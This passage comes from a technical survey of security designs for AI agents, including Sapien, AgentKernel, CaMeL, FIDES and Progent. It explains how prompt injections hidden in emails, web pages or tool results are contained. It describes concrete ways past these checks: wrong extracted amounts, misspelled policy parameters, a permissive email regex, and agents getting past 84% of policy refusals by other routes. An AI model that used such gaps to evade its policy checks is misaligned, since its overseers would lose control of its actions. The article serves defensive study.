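They tested the policies by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, it blocked 65%, compared with 32% for the list. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. Writing a policy for a Toolathlon task took nearly two and a half minutes on average.

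### An allowlist for each tool run

The rules in Conseca, Progent and Sapien apply to the call that starts a tool, not to what the tool does afterwards. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending each decision to the kernel. Before every tool run, the system would compute which files, servers and name lookups the tool may use, based on the permissions declared for the agent and the tool and on where the data came from. A privileged program would load this list into the kernel through eBPF and pause any process that went beyond it, including the tool's child processes.

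In Ana's task, the test runner could have access to the project's files but no servers, and the installer could have access to both the files and PyPI. If the tool's developer, the company running the agent and the current context each set limits, AgentKernel would permit only what all three allow.

AgentKernel is still a proposal. Zou and colleagues report no performance or security measurements under realistic workloads. They also leave open who writes the declared permissions and how to check that a declaration matches what the tool does. Those declarations would determine how closely the allowlist fits the request.

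| Design | Input | Who writes the policy | Where the check runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractWarden | Listed files and directories | A model suggests, a person decides | Kernel | 570 successful test runs, no user study |
| Conseca | The request and trusted information | A model | Harness | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, against 14.0 without a policy |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | A model, with approval for wider access | Between the agent and its tools | AgentDojo attacks down from 39.9% to 1.0% |
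| Sapien | The request and tool descriptions | A model | Harness | 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks blocked |
| AgentKernel | Declared permissions and data origins | Left open | Harness and kernel | No measurements yet |

### Labels on values in CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES apply information-flow control above the kernel. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two models. One reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts values from untrusted text but can't instruct the first. A special Python interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.

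Suppose Ana asks an agent to pay her landlord the amount in his latest email. The program might look like this simplified sketch:

```python
email   = latest_email("landlord")
amount  = extract("rent due", email)    # source: email
account = saved_payee("landlord")       # source: Ana's payee list
send_money(account, amount)
```

The planning model writes this program before either model reads the email, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add another payment. It also can't replace the account number, because that comes from Ana's payee list. But it could still make the second model extract the wrong amount.

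CaMeL's policies are Python functions that run when the program calls a tool. A policy could allow `send_money` only if the recipient came from Ana or her payee list. An account number taken from an email would have the email as its source, so the interpreter would refuse the payment. The capabilities in Alhindi's seL4 experiment couldn't distinguish recipients by source.

However, the same check would refuse some legitimate payments. If Ana asks the agent to pay a new supplier's bill, the correct account number and an attacker's may both come from the bill, so they would have identical labels. Ana would first have to confirm the recipient or add the supplier to her payee list.

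The labels called "capabilities" in CaMeL are information for the policy to check, not unforgeable references to objects. Holding a labelled account number therefore gives a program no right to pay that account. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) accordingly treats each capability as a pair of labels, one for sources and one for readers. The interpreter enforces the policy and is part of the trusted computing base. The kernel has no record of the labels, so if a tool starts another program, that program can pass the data on without them.

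*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a system, TACIT, that puts the restrictions on code instead of data. Before a function runs, the compiler can reject it if it would print classified data or send that data over the network. Agents can use the full Scala language, whereas CaMeL limits them to a subset of Python in which they can't define their own functions.

FIDES also labels data, separately for secrecy and trustworthiness. Shi and colleagues point out that somebody has to label the data sources in advance. Tiffany and colleagues add that information-flow systems generally approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. These systems therefore don't catch an agent that misunderstands the user when no attacker is involved.

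*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL with separate channels for trusted instructions and data, and keeps the labels on data that moves between agents. Its tests used only a trivial security policy, so they don't show how well checks on those labels would work.

### Whether to check intent above the kernel

Some researchers would check intent above the kernel and use the kernel only to enforce limits that hold for every task, such as the block on Ana's SSH key. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules written at too low a level become brittle. In their example, a browser agent works by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks would make little sense, so a sandbox called ceLLMate checks the resulting web requests instead. Shi and colleagues make a similar case for checking tool calls, which have names and clearly separated arguments. "Send Slack messages only to alice" is a simple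 rule for tool calls but not for the kernel, which handles only encrypted data on a connection to Slack.

The opposing argument is that checks above the kernel miss what happens inside a running program. *ContractWarden* points out that one approved call can start a shell, an interpreter and many other processes. ActPlane's tests support this: the systems that checked tool calls handled almost none of the violations hidden in supporting files. Even Tiffany and colleagues, who check tool calls, concede that their rules can't determine whether a program passed to a general Python tool does what the user wants. They blocked such a tool in their Toolathlon tests.

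Which argument is stronger depends on the agent's tools. In AgentDojo, each tool does one well-defined thing, so a check on its inputs covers nearly everything that matters. A kernel rule would add little to a good check on `send_money`. The results for Progent and Sapien are therefore weak evidence about a coding agent, whose main tool can run any program. For that agent, some kernel limits should change with the task, as Ana's access to PyPI does.

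Moving every check into the kernel wouldn't work either, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because the kernel has no record of why the agent acts. The ContractWarden paper recommends using Landlock to set the maximum permissions, ContractWarden to protect the files that matter for the task, and the harness to handle meaning and explanations. The harness would still need a reliable way to turn "install freezegun" into permissions for specific directories and servers. ActPlane's rule-writing model does something similar for project rules, and AgentKernel proposes doing it for every tool run.

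### Errors in generated policies

Models that write permissions make the same two kinds of mistake as people do. Tiffany and colleagues found policies that were too narrow because the model had guessed wrongly about data it couldn't read. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". Others left out a tool that the agent needed for reading. Agents got past 84% of refusals on Toolathlon within one retry, often because another route was available. On AgentDojo, refusals mostly blocked the action the user had asked for, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

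Other policies were too broad. Some named the correct GitHub repository but not the file, so an attacker could change any other file in the repository. One contained a misspelled parameter name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's description would catch that error. Better models should make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

On Toolathlon, 84% of the attacks that Sapien didn't block depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent was supposed to write. In one, the attacker tried to make the agent report a candidate's rejection as a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. The agent is allowed to write that file, so a rule about its path can't block a false summary without also blocking an honest one. Sapien can use another model to compare the summary with its source, but the source may contain instructions that manipulate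 this model too.

### When the task changes

A policy that fits one request may block the next. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the model's input and writing a new policy from scratch for the follow-up request to summarise GitLab issue 745. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. Progent keeps the input and requests approval for wider access, so its security depends on whoever answers the approval request.

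If the user's request refers to tasks written somewhere else, Sapien writes part of the policy later. For a request to complete the items on a web page, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch that page. Sapien then writes the rest from the page's contents, as if the user had typed them. This is reasonable if only the user can edit the page, but anyone else who can edit it can add a harmful task, and Sapien will write permissions for it.

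### Approving a policy that users can't read

Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that developers could ask users to approve a policy before the agent starts. Few users can read the patterns that the program enforces, so most would have to rely on the explanations beside them. In the example about urgent emails, the recipient must be on Alice's list of work contacts, according to the explanation. But the pattern matches any address that contains `@work.com`, including `eve@work.com.example.org`, which belongs to a different domain. A user who approved the policy based on its explanation would unknowingly permit emails to strangers. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, perhaps automated ones, to check that the explanations match the patterns.

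ContractWarden's three settings are much easier to understand, but they can't express a rule about email recipients. Progent reduces the number of decisions instead. Only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Fewer questions help with fatigue, but people can still answer them badly, as Yan's participants did.

A solver like Progent's could make these questions easier to answer. When it finds that a new policy is wider than the old one, it can usually produce a specific call that only the new policy allows. Ana may not understand a pattern for account numbers, but she could recognise that she doesn't want to send £900 to an account she has never used.
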